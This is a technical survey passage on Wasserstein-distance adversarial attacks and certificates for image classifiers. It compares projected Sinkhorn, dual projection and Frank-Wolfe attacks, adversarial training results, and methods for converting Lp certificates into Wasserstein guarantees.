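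A projection can therefore undo much of the progress PGD makes in a gradient step. The effect is worst with small steps, because when w is close to x, the term ‖w − z‖² is tiny and entropy dominates the objective. A large step makes that term matter more, which Wu and colleagues believe is why the attack works with steps of 0.1 but barely lowers accuracy with much smaller ones. However, large steps also make the search erratic, and it may never settle on a good solution.

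### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues started each image with a small ball and enlarged it until the classifier made a mistake. On MNIST, the radius began at 0.3 and grew by 10% every ten PGD steps, for at most 200 steps, up to about 2. On CIFAR-10, it began at 0.001 and grew by 17% every ten steps, for at most 400 steps, up to about 0.53. The radius at which an image first fools the network is an upper bound on the distance to its nearest adversarial example. Counting the images still classified correctly at each radius gives the whole curve of adversarial accuracy from a single run, instead of a separate attack for each radius.

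| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 98.9 | 0.5 | about 50 |
| MNIST, standard training | 98.9 | 1.0 | about 6 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 94.7 | 0.1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, certified for L∞ | 66 | 0.1 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on this attack | 80.7 | 0.1 | 76 |

The attack broke both standard networks. On MNIST, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker move half a digit's brightness by one pixel, which was enough to fool the network about half the time. Hu, Salman and colleagues later ran the same attack on a standard MNIST network and found that it needed an average radius of 0.443. Attacking the whole test set took 34 minutes on one graphics processor, so the approximation made a previously impractical attack fast.

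The attack was valid, so these 2019 figures show that the standard networks were at least this fragile. The networks were probably even more fragile, because the attack left so much of its budget unused. Later attacks with more accurate projections confirmed this.

The CIFAR-10 network with the L∞ certificate, which covers changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, was not trained against Wasserstein attacks. Yet at a radius of 0.1 its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%, while the standard network's fell from 94.7% to 3%. Wong and colleagues took this as a sign that L∞ robustness carries over to Wasserstein attacks on CIFAR-10. The certificate doesn't guarantee this, because turning one black pixel value white with brightness from its neighbours changes that value by 255/255 but uses less than a hundredth of the Wasserstein budget on an average CIFAR-10 picture. The 61% is accuracy under attack,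 and an attack that spreads its changes thinly is a mild test for a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel.

### Adversarial training against the attack

Because each projection took well under a second, Wong and colleagues could use the attack in adversarial training. They again increased the radius during the attack, starting at 0.1 for each MNIST training picture and multiplying it by 1.4 every five steps, up to about 2.1. On CIFAR-10 the radius started at 0.01 and grew by a factor of 1.5, up to about 0.38. The attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network, so the network trained on each picture at roughly the smallest radius that fooled it at the time, and they didn't have to choose one radius for the whole dataset.

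On CIFAR-10, this raised adversarial accuracy at radius 0.1 from 3% to 76%, the main defensive result in Wong and colleagues' abstract. Clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. The trained network kept about 94% of its correct answers under attack, compared with about 92% for the network certified for L∞. Most of its advantage over that network therefore came from higher clean accuracy, which may be partly due to its larger architecture.

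The trained network that Wong and colleagues released has a clean accuracy of 97.3% on MNIST. When Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn with the original settings at a radius of 0.5, this network's accuracy was 86.5% and the standard network's was 40.1%.

All of these gains were measured against the attack used in training. A network can learn to resist the thin, outline-shaped changes that projected Sinkhorn produces without resisting other images in the Wasserstein ball. Wu and colleagues' more accurate attacks reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to almost zero, and they concluded that it had overfitted to projected Sinkhorn in this way.

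Hu, Salman and colleagues found a much simpler way to make the trained network fail. When they divided every pixel value in the MNIST test pictures by 30, the network misclassified 86% of them. The original definition scales each picture to mass 1, which removes any difference in overall brightness, so the dimmed pictures were at a Wasserstein distance of zero from the originals. The attack had never produced such pictures in training because it restores the original brightness after each projection. Hu, Salman and colleagues rule them out by requiring total brightness to stay the same.

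Wong and colleagues also looked for a certificate, but found that the interval bounds many certificates rely on give almost no information about Wasserstein perturbations.

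## How much stronger are attacks that solve the transport problem accurately?

In tests by Wu and colleagues, an attacker who solved the transport problem accurately needed about a third of the radius that projected Sinkhorn needed to do similar damage on MNIST, and less than a fifth on CIFAR-10. They also took two random pictures 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The correct projection is exactly 0.5 from the ball's centre. Projected Sinkhorn returned a picture at distance 0.267 with the strongest entropy term they tried, 0.402 with a weaker one, and 0.437 with the weakest that did not cause numerical errors. That weakest setting took 205 rounds, compared with 28 for the strongest. Both of their new algorithms reached 0.500.

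Such errors stall PGD because they undo much of each gradient step, especially when the steps are small. At step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001, the image stayed near the centre of the ball and accuracy barely fell.

Weakening the entropy term helps only up to a point, and the problem grows with picture size. On an evenly grey picture with n pixels, a plan that leaves all the mass in place has an entropy of log n, while a plan that spreads each pixel's mass over the whole picture has twice that. The possible gain in entropy therefore grows with n, while the squared-distance term meant to keep the mass in place is close to zero. Larger pictures need a weaker entropy term, but weakening it slows the algorithm and eventually causes numerical overflow. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues could reduce the entropy weight from 1/1,000 to 1/1,500 at radii up to 0.3, but 1/2,000 failed at every radius.

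### Searching over plans instead of pictures

Their remedy starts by changing the unknown. Projected Sinkhorn takes a gradient step on the picture and then looks for a plan that justifies the result. Wu and colleagues run the whole attack on the transport plan Π and read the picture off it:

maximize over Π ≥ 0: L(z, y), where zj = Σi Πij

subject to Σj Πij = xi for every i, and Σij Πij Cij ≤ δ

Here x holds the original pixel values, L is the classifier's loss for the true label y, and δ is the radius ε times the picture's total brightness. The column sums of the plan form the attacked picture z, so they are no longer fixed in advance. Each remaining row condition involves a single pixel, and only the budget δ connects the rows.

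Computing the gradient takes no more computation than before. Increasing Πij by a small amount increases pixel j by the same amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Πij is its derivative with respect to pixel j. One ordinary backward pass through the network therefore gives the derivatives for all entries of Π.

### Dual projection

After a gradient step, the table of plan entries, G, usually breaks the conditions. The attacker then needs the valid plan nearest to G, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries. Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto the row conditions and the budget condition in turn, but it converged slowly.

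Dual projection, the faster method, applies a penalty ψ to each unit of transport cost. For a fixed ψ, each row can be solved separately. The algorithm subtracts ψCij from each entry of G, then replaces each row with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that adds up to xi. This second step, called projection onto a simplex, subtracts the same constant from every entry in the row and sets negative results to zero. The algorithm finds the constant by sorting the row's entries.

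That leaves a single unknown, ψ. If the resulting plan's transport cost is above δ, ψ is too low, and if it is below δ, ψ is too high. A formula gives an upper limit for ψ, and the algorithm repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range and discards half of it. In practice the range started at a width of two or three, so 15 halvings located ψ to within about 0.0001. The algorithm then uses the upper end of the final range, which keeps the transport cost within δ.

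In a simple example, a white pixel of value 1 sits beside a black one, and the budget is 0.1. The original plan leaves all the brightness in place, so the white pixel's row is (1, 0). Suppose a gradient step changes it to (1, 0.6). With no penalty on movement, the projection subtracts 0.3 from both entries and gives (0.7, 0.3), which moves three times as much brightness as the budget allows. A penalty of 0.4 first reduces the row to (1, 0.2), and the projection then gives (0.9, 0.1), which uses the budget exactly. To find this penalty, the algorithm would start with a range from 0 to 3, try 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and close in on 0.4.

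Wu and colleagues kept the 5 × 5 local transport plans of the earlier attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round of dual projection ran five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn. Fifteen rounds were enough, whereas projected Sinkhorn with its original MNIST settings took 80 to 92. A single MNIST projection was therefore accurate and roughly 30 to 40 times faster. On ImageNet, each round was about twice as fast on one graphics processor but slightly slower on another.

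### Frank-Wolfe with a smoothed linear step

The second attack avoids projection by using the Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956 for quadratic programs. At each step, the attacker approximates the loss as linear, finds the valid plan that is best under that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. A weighted average of two valid plans is also valid, so the attack never leaves the ball. At step t, Wu and colleagues move a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way, so they don't need to tune a step size.

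*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) notes that a short formula solves the linear problem for an Lp ball. A Wasserstein ball requires a linear program over the whole plan. The attacker has to minimize Σij Πij Hij, where Hij is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to Πij, under the same row and budget conditions as before. With a penalty ψ on transport, the best plan sends all of each pixel's mass to the destination j with the lowest Hij + ψCij.

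However, the correct Lagrange multiplier for the transport budget does not by itself determine the transport plan. In a small example adapted from Wu and colleagues, moving mass from a white pixel to a black neighbour lowers the objective by 2 per unit, and the budget is 0.1. The best plan moves all the mass if the multiplier is below 2 and none if it is above 2. At exactly 2, every split is equally good, including one that exceeds the budget tenfold, so a rounding error can produce an invalid attack.

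Wu and colleagues resolve the tie by adding an entropy term with a small weight γ. For each price, there is then exactly one plan:

Πij = xi · exp(−(Hij + ψCij)/γ) / Σk exp(−(Hik + ψCik)/γ)

Mass now shifts smoothly from one destination to another as the price changes. With γ = 0.001, the white pixel sends exactly a tenth of its mass when the price is about 2.002, and the same halving search can find that price.

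This entropy term does much less harm than the one in projected Sinkhorn, which is weighed against a squared distance that is close to zero after a small step. This one is weighed against the gradient, which Wu and colleagues rescale at every step so that its largest entry is 1. A small γ also does not slow the search for ψ. Each round needs no sorting, so it runs two to three times faster than a round of dual projection.

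### Keeping pixel values in range

Neither method limits how bright a pixel can become. This matters most on MNIST, where many pixels are already fully white. If a white pixel receives 0.5 from a neighbour, its value becomes 1.5, which standard image files cannot store.

Lp attacks clip pixel values above 1, which moves them closer to the original and keeps the picture inside the Lp ball. In a Wasserstein attack, clipping a pixel from 1.5 to 1 would remove 0.5 of brightness and leave the Wasserstein distance undefined. The more accurate attacks make this problem worse. In the batch of 100 MNIST pictures attacked at radius 0.5, dual projection produced pixel values of up to 4.12, compared with 1.47 for projected Sinkhorn, and in the worst picture 15.8% of the mass was above the limit.

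Wu and colleagues therefore correct the plan after the attack by replacing it with the nearest one that satisfies the row and budget conditions and delivers at most 1 to each pixel. To find it, they give each pixel a penalty that discourages deliveries once the pixel is full, and alternate between adjusting these penalties and searching for ψ. A few hundred rounds bring the pixel values into range to about three decimal places. In the same batch, the correction reduced the average distance from the originals from 0.493 to 0.445, still about four times the distance under projected Sinkhorn.

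Correcting the images to meet the brightness limit is too slow to repeat after every gradient step, so the attack does it once at the end. The gradient steps therefore don't account for the limit, and the correction can reverse some of the increase in loss. On MNIST at radius 0.1, dual projection reduced accuracy to 42.6% before the correction but only to 63.4% after it.

### How far accuracy falls

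Wu and colleagues attacked the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Wong and colleagues had used, and a 50-layer network on the first 100 ImageNet validation images. The table gives accuracy under attack. Results for the two new methods are after the brightness correction, and those for projected Sinkhorn use the weakest entropy term that caused no numerical errors at each radius.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn (%) | Dual projection (%) | Frank-Wolfe (%) |
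|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 0.1 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST | 98.9 | 0.3 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 98.9 | 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 0.001 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 0.005 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | 72.0 | 0.001 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 72.0 | 0.005 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.001 was enough to make the network fail on about 70% of the test set. In 2019, Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce the same network's accuracy to 3%. Dual projection reduced it to 3.4% with a radius of 0.005.

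The projected Sinkhorn figures may even overstate that attack's strength, because Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct its images, so they let them exceed the brightness limit. The exact ImageNet percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small. The 7% accuracy that remained under dual projection may also be due more to the correction than to the network's robustness, since accuracy was zero at every radius before the correction.

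Even with an accurate projection, PGD may not find the strongest attack in the ball, because it can stop at a poor local maximum and the local transport plans exclude longer moves. The new figures are therefore still upper bounds on robustness, though much tighter than the earlier ones.

Perturbations from the 2019 attack tend to follow the shapes in the image. Wu and colleagues traced this to the attack's entropy term by running Frank-Wolfe with the entropy weight γ set to 0.001 and then to 10, changing nothing else. Only the larger value produced the effect. A perturbation that follows the image's shapes therefore suggests a large approximation error, in which case the attacker may need a larger radius than a more accurate attack would.

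### A stronger attack that keeps the old projection

Hu, Salman and colleagues improved the attack in the same year without an exact solver. They first examined errors in the definition of the threat model. Besides the dimming flaw, they found that clipping becomes unsafe as attacks improve. Stronger attacks combined with the original projection and clipping produced images that exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

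Their correction builds the brightness limit into the projection. On a picture scaled to mass 1, a fully bright pixel holds a mass of r, which is 1 divided by the picture's total brightness. They add the condition zj ≤ r to the entropy-regularized program, with one more multiplier φj for each pixel. The projected picture becomes

z = w − (β + φ)/λ, where φj = max(0, λ(wj − r) − βj)

For a pixel below the limit, φj is zero and the formula is the same as in projected Sinkhorn. For a pixel that would exceed the limit, substituting φj into the first equation gives zj = r, so the pixel stops at full brightness. The extra condition increased the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78. Starting each projection from the multipliers of the previous step reduced the time to 38 minutes.

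Hu, Salman and colleagues then changed the gradient step in two ways. The 2019 attack used only the sign of the gradient, so it changed a pixel that hardly affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly. They made the change proportional to the gradient, which concentrates it on the pixels that affect the loss most. They also allowed a step to change a pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. On an average MNIST digit, the old step of 0.1 in pixel value is about 0.1% of the mass, so the new maximum is about 60 times larger.

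The next table shows the two changes separately. The attacks target the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack. The radii are multiplied by the number of pixels, so on MNIST, 50, 100 and 500 correspond to about 0.06, 0.13 and 0.64 before this scaling.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy (%) at 50 / 100 / 500 | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) at 50 / 100 / 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' original | 100 / 94 / 83 | 82 / 82 / 80 |
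| With larger steps | 94 / 88 / 12 | 70 / 55 / 1 |
| With larger steps proportional to the gradient | 68 / 39 / 1 | 35 / 20 / 1 |

Larger steps alone break both networks at the largest radius. At smaller radii, the direction of the step matters a great deal too. (The MNIST accuracies start at 100%, above the 97.3% clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured for Wong and colleagues' released network, so they probably count only some of the test pictures.)

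In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the projected Sinkhorn baseline also used the sign of the gradient, while dual projection used steps proportional to the gradient. Some of the difference between 65.6% and 3.4% on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the better step rather than the better projection. On a standard MNIST network, the attack of Hu, Salman and colleagues needed an average radius of 0.135, compared with 0.460 for the old step with their corrected projection. Dual projection fools half the images at a radius between 0.1 and 0.2, so the two approaches seem about equally strong on this kind of network.

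Dual projection reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network trained against projected Sinkhorn to 1.1% at radius 0.1, while Hu, Salman and colleagues still measured 39% at the larger radius of 0.13. If both groups attacked the same released network, as seems likely, the accurate projection found adversarial examples that the approximate one missed.

### Training against the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues used Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training because it was their fastest attack. On MNIST they trained at a fixed radius of 0.3 with 40 attack steps per image, since training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 0.005 and at most 30 steps. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under projected Sinkhorn, dual projection and Frank-Wolfe, at radii of 0.1 and 0.5 on MNIST and 0.001 and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

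| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Smaller radius (%) | Larger radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8 | 30.3 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 72.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 76.8 | 56.8 |

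On MNIST, training against the weak attack made the network far more fragile at radius 0.1 than a network without such training. On CIFAR-10, the same method protected the network against attacks it had not been trained on, although training against Frank-Wolfe protected it more. The improvement from 41.2% to 56.8% did not reduce clean accuracy.

These figures depend heavily on the attack. Against the MNIST network trained on projected Sinkhorn, Frank-Wolfe with the brightness correction left 4.8% accuracy at radius 0.1 but 39.6% at radius 0.5. The larger ball contains every picture in the smaller one, so true robustness cannot rise with the radius. Without the correction, accuracy fell steadily to zero, so the correction had weakened the attack. The 59.7% on MNIST could be too high for the same reason. Dual projection reduced that network's accuracy to 44.6% before the correction, and an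 attack that respected the brightness limit at every step might leave less than 59.7%.

Hu, Salman and colleagues also trained networks on their own attack, with a radius that grew from 0.1 to 10. At a scaled radius of 100, their MNIST network kept 81% accuracy against that attack, compared with 39% for the earlier trained network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 52% and 20%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at 43% as the scaled radius grew from 200 to 1,600. This plateau is suspicious because an attack with eight times the radius should do more damage. The attack may have stopped finding better adversarial images, and steps larger than 8% of the mass caused numerical errors.

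### Attacks since 2020

No attack published between 2020 and October 2026 appears to be stronger than these on single images. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) present a faster attack. It runs PGD on the net mass moved between adjacent pixels, which takes 1,512 numbers for an MNIST image. With both attacks limited to 30 steps, theirs was about 160 times faster than Wong and colleagues', but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger. They call these first experiments and did not compare their attack with the two stronger ones from 2020.

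The 2019 attack, projected Sinkhorn, also stayed in use after better ones existed. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) describes a method that reconstructs the original picture from an attacked one, and tests it on projected Sinkhorn at radius 0.1. These perturbations were harder to reverse than the Lp ones the method was trained on. A test with dual projection might give a different result, because that attack's perturbations are sparse and do not follow outlines.

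Most later papers with "Wasserstein" attacks address other problems. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) minimizes the distance to the original instead of restricting the attack to a fixed ball. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) compares the patches of two pictures, and *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) attacks one-dimensional signals, for which a formula gives the distance. The W-PGD attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) spreads its budget over a whole dataset. The dataset-level attack of Le and colleagues can also divide one picture's probability among several altered versions.

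Better optimization might still strengthen the attacks on single images. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* reports that newer variants of Frank-Wolfe substantially outperform the basic method inside Lp balls, especially for L1. Wu and colleagues used the basic method, and nobody seems to have tried the newer variants on Wasserstein balls around images.

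## Why do existing certificates not simply carry over?

By 2019, researchers had built many certificates for Lp balls. To certify a classifier on a Wasserstein ball, one could run an Lp verifier directly on the ball or convert an existing Lp certificate into a Wasserstein radius. Wong and colleagues concluded that the direct approach fails because most verifiers rely on interval bounds. Conversion is valid but gives small certified radii.

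### Why interval bounds fail

Many verifiers begin by giving every pixel an interval of possible values. Each unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of pixels. To find that unit's interval, the verifier sets each pixel to the end of its interval that makes the sum largest, then to the end that makes it smallest. It repeats this for the later layers.

The intervals matter most at the ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is linear for every allowed image. If the interval includes zero, the verifier has to use a looser approximation, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

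An L∞ ball is a list of intervals, one per pixel, so this first step loses nothing. In a Wasserstein ball, however, Wong and colleagues point out that an attacker can move all the mass of one pixel to its neighbours, or fill the pixel from them, while staying within a small Wasserstein distance of the original image. Any single pixel can therefore reach its minimum or maximum value, so its interval covers the full range from 0 to 1 and gives the verifier no information.

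How soon this happens depends on the radius. Emptying a pixel into an adjacent one has a transport cost equal to the pixel's mass. A fully bright pixel has the most mass, about 0.0098 in an average MNIST digit and 0.0007 in an average CIFAR-10 picture. The radii used in attacks are mostly larger. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, the attacker can turn a black pixel fully white even if the nearest white pixel is ten positions away, so the intervals are useless for most of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.001 is enough to empty any pixel.

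Below these thresholds, the intervals still give some information. A pixel value can change by at most the radius times the total brightness, which is about 0.1 for a radius of 0.001 on an average MNIST digit. A network with an L∞ certificate for changes of up to 0.1 therefore has a Wasserstein certificate of about 0.001 on such a digit. Wong and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with that L∞ certificate and found it much more robust than a standard network. Their CIFAR-10 network, certified for changes of 2/255, has a guaranteed Wasserstein radius of about 0.000005 on an average picture. That is nearly 20,000 times smaller than the radius of 0.1 at which it kept 61% accuracy under their attack.

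Even where the intervals are narrow, they don't account for the single budget that all pixels share. For example, suppose an evenly grey picture has 28 by 28 pixels, each with the value 0.5, and the radius allows any one pixel to change by 0.1. An attacker who raises one pixel by 0.1 must take that brightness from elsewhere, which uses the whole budget. The absolute changes add up to at most 0.2. The intervals allow all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once, for a total of 78.4, which is 392 times as much.

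Per-pixel intervals also allow the total brightness to change. Suppose a first-layer unit adds up all the pixels. Its value is 392 for the grey picture and every other picture in the Wasserstein ball around it, because moving brightness does not change the sum. Interval arithmetic, however, gives a range from about 314 to 470.

### The dual objective still works

The rest of the verification method adapts easily. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) poses its problem for a general set of allowed inputs, such as an Lp ball. Wong and colleagues explain that this method and their own earlier certificates, which also use duality, need only the largest value of the weighted sum Σj cj zj over all images z in the set, for a fixed list of weights c.

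For a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x, this is a linear program over transport plans. Wong and colleagues add their usual entropy term and obtain a simpler version of projected Sinkhorn. The α and ψ updates stay the same, but β is fixed at λc, which removes the step that uses the Lambert W function.

One can also bound the sum without an entropy term. Charging a price ψ for each unit of transport cost, as Wu and colleagues do in their Frank-Wolfe attack, separates the problem into one small choice per pixel. Linear programming duality then gives

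max over z in the ball of Σj cj zj = min over ψ ≥ 0 of [ ψε + Σi xi · maxj (cj − ψCij) ]

The mass at each pixel i moves to the destination with the highest weight after subtracting the transport penalty. Any ψ gives a valid upper bound, and the best ψ gives the exact maximum. For a white pixel with weight 0 next to a black one with weight 2, and a budget of 0.1, setting ψ = 2 gives a bound of 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. The attacker can achieve this by moving 0.1 of the mass, for a gain of 2 per unit.

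This subproblem is easier for a certificate than for an attack. An attack needs a specific transport plan, and Wu and colleagues added an entropy term because the optimal dual variable does not determine one. A certificate needs only the maximum value, which is the same for every optimal plan.

The formula also suggests that the obstacle is less fundamental than Wong and colleagues thought. Every unit in the first layer is a weighted sum of pixels, so a verifier could use the formula to bound each unit directly, without pixel intervals. For the unit that adds up all the pixels, setting the formula's multiplier to zero gives the exact total as the upper bound, and repeating the calculation with the signs reversed gives the same total as the lower bound. Later layers would still need approximations, but these would start from bounds that respect the shared budget.

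The same difficulty arises with distances other than Wasserstein. In an L1 ball of radius 1 on ordinary pixel values, any single pixel can go from black to white, so the intervals are just as useless. Wong and colleagues name L0 and L1 attacks as cases that do not convert naturally to intervals. L1 certificates still exist, including the one from Laplace noise.

### Converting an Lp certificate

A classifier's certificate on an Lp ball also covers a Wasserstein ball if every image in the Wasserstein ball lies in the Lp ball. Converting the certificate therefore requires an upper bound on the Lp size of a perturbation with a given Wasserstein distance (W1).

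Levine and Feizi prove such a limit for the L1 norm. For two pictures x and x′, each scaled to mass 1,

‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ 2 · W1(x, x′)

The L1 norm of the change to an image is at most 2 · W1. An optimal transport plan between the original and perturbed images moves some total mass M. All of this mass travels at least one pixel, so M is at most W1. Moving an amount m lowers one pixel by m and raises another by m, which adds at most 2m to the L1 norm of the change. The whole plan therefore changes the image by at most 2M in L1, which is at most 2 · W1.

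No factor smaller than 2 would work for every pair of images. Levine and Feizi give the example of an image with all its mass on one pixel, where half of that mass moves to an adjacent pixel. W1 is 0.5, and the L1 change is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, twice W1.

Levine and Feizi stop at L1, but the same reasoning gives a bound for L2. Moving an amount m from one pixel to another changes the picture by −m in one place and +m in the other, and the L2 norm of that change is √(m² + m²) = √2 · m. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the combined change is at most the sum of the norms of the separate moves. It is therefore at most √2 · M, and so

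‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ √2 · W1(x, x′)

The example with half the mass also attains this bound, because the L2 norm of (−0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71. For L∞ the factor is 1, which is the limit used in the interval calculations above.

| Norm | Largest change for a given W1 | Wasserstein radius from an Lp radius R |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 · W1 | R/2 |
| L2 | √2 · W1 | R/√2 |
| L∞ | W1 | R |

All three rows hold for both ground distances, because different pixels are at least 1 apart in either. The rows assume that R refers to images scaled to mass 1. For a certificate stated in ordinary pixel values, R is the certified radius divided by the image's total brightness. A classifier's certified L∞ radius is usually far smaller than its L1 or L2 radius, so the table doesn't imply that L∞ certificates are best for conversion.

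The bounds are tight for some changes and loose for others. When the striped row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes greyer by 0.4 per pixel, W1 is 0.4 and the L1 change, on the scale of mass 1, is 0.8, which equals the limit. When the row with two solid halves becomes greyer by the same amount, the L1 change is again 0.8, but W1 is 1.2 and the limit is 2.4. Here the mass has to move three pixels on average, which the L1 norm does not measure.

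### Why there is no useful bound in the other direction

A small L1 change can move mass from one side of an image to the other. If 1% of the mass moves to an adjacent pixel, the L1 change is 0.02 and W1 is 0.01. If it moves between opposite corners of an MNIST image, the L1 change is the same, but W1 is 0.54 with the L1 ground distance, because the corners are 54 steps apart.

A reverse bound is W1 ≤ (D/2) · ‖x − x′‖₁, where D is the greatest distance between two pixels. It holds because half of the L1 change is the mass that has to move, and that mass can travel at most D. The bound weakens as images get larger, with D/2 rising from 27 on MNIST to 223 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.

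Certifying a Wasserstein radius through L1 requires the classifier to withstand images that an attacker limited to that Wasserstein radius could not produce. For a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the classifier needs an L1 certificate of 0.02. On MNIST, that L1 ball can include images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.54 from the original, and it always includes images with a different total mass, for which the Wasserstein distance is undefined.

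### The baseline: pixel-space Laplace smoothing

Levine and Feizi use the L1 conversion to build the baseline for their own defence. It is ordinary randomized smoothing with independent Laplace noise on every pixel of a picture scaled to mass 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the lower confidence bound on the leading class's share of the votes. When p is above one half, the Laplace certificate guarantees an L1 radius of σ/(2√2) · ln(p/(1 − p)). Halving it gives the certified Wasserstein radius ρ:

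ρ = σ/(4√2) · ln(p/(1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the L1 radius is about 0.016 and ρ is about 0.008. On an average MNIST digit, this covers moving about 80% of one white pixel's brightness by one pixel.

Even this small guarantee needs heavy noise. When pixel values are scaled to sum to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to about 1.0 in ordinary pixel values on an average digit, which is the full difference between black and white. The noise also changes the total brightness. Because the noise is independent across the 784 pixels, the standard deviation of its sum is 28 times 0.01, or 28% of the image's mass. The base classifier has to handle these random changes in brightness, although no Wasserstein attack can cause them.

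Any certificate designed for Wasserstein balls should at least do better than this baseline. Wasserstein smoothing does so in Levine and Feizi's tests.

### Certificates that use no noise

Wegel and colleagues found a way to use ordinary L1 verifiers without smoothing. They represent an image by the net mass that must move between adjacent pixels to turn a fixed reference image R into it. Levine and Feizi had introduced this representation for smoothing, and it turns the Wasserstein problem into an L1 problem.

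The pixel values are x = R + Aδ, where δ is the list of net amounts and A is a fixed matrix that subtracts each amount from one pixel and adds it to the next. If the first layer of the network computes Vx + b, substituting R + Aδ for x gives VAδ + (VR + b). The modified network has the same form and gives the same answers as the original, but takes δ as its input, so an existing L1 verifier can run on it unchanged.

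This avoids the problem with pixel intervals. Over an L1 ball of radius ε, a weighted sum can rise by at most ε times its largest absolute weight, because all the entries share the total of ε. For a unit that adds up all the pixels, every weight in the modified layer is zero, because whatever leaves one pixel enters another.

The L1 ball contains some lists δ that would give pixels a negative brightness. Wegel and colleagues can exclude these. The remaining region is convex with flat faces, and some verifiers can handle it. With an exact verifier, the certified radius would equal the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In one example with a linear classifier, excluding these lists increased the radius by a factor of about 1.6.

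The main experiment used FROWN, a conservative verifier, on a three-layer network and 100 MNIST images. The six reference images included random noise, single bright pixels and actual digits. The average certified radius hardly depended on the reference, but the radius for an individual image often did. Every one of these certificates is valid, so the largest can be used for each image, and doing this improved the results substantially.

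Wegel and colleagues report certified robustness about four times that of a smoothed classifier from Levine and Feizi with a similar base accuracy of around 98%. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison on a small network. Part of the gain may come from the ground distance, since Wegel and colleagues certify for L1, whereas Levine and Feizi's published radii include a division by √2 for L2. FROWN works poorly on deep networks, unlike smoothing. Wegel and colleagues do not claim better guarantees in general. They called for large empirical evaluations, but none appears to have followed by October 2026.

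Other papers with similar names do not solve this problem. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) deals with Wasserstein balls around a whole dataset. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applies Wasserstein smoothing to one-dimensional signals but does not derive a new certificate.

No published certificate for Wasserstein balls around single images appears to use a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast a network's output can change. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states its general guarantee for p-norm balls. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of Lipschitz networks, discusses W1 as a distance between two data distributions, a measure that some image generators use in training.

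Such a certificate is possible in principle. When a small amount of mass moves to an adjacent pixel, a class score changes by that amount times the difference between the score's derivatives at the two pixels. If a network kept this difference below a known limit for every adjacent pair and every input, it would have a Lipschitz constant for W1 with the L1 ground distance. Existing Lipschitz networks instead limit the size of the whole gradient, which also restricts their response to changes in total brightness.

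## How does a flow representation turn Wasserstein distance into an L1 norm?

A transport plan lists how much mass goes from each pixel to every other pixel. A flow describes the same change more briefly by listing only the mass that passes between adjacent pixels. With the L1 ground distance, the Wasserstein distance W1 between two images equals the smallest total flow, measured by the L1 norm, that turns one into the other. Levine and Feizi use this equality to apply existing L1 certificates to Wasserstein perturbations.

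### A single row of pixels

A row of n pixels has n − 1 borders between neighbours. Let δi be the net mass that crosses from pixel i to pixel i + 1, with a negative value for net movement to the left. Each pixel gains what crosses its left border and loses what crosses its right border:

x′i = xi + δi−1 − δi

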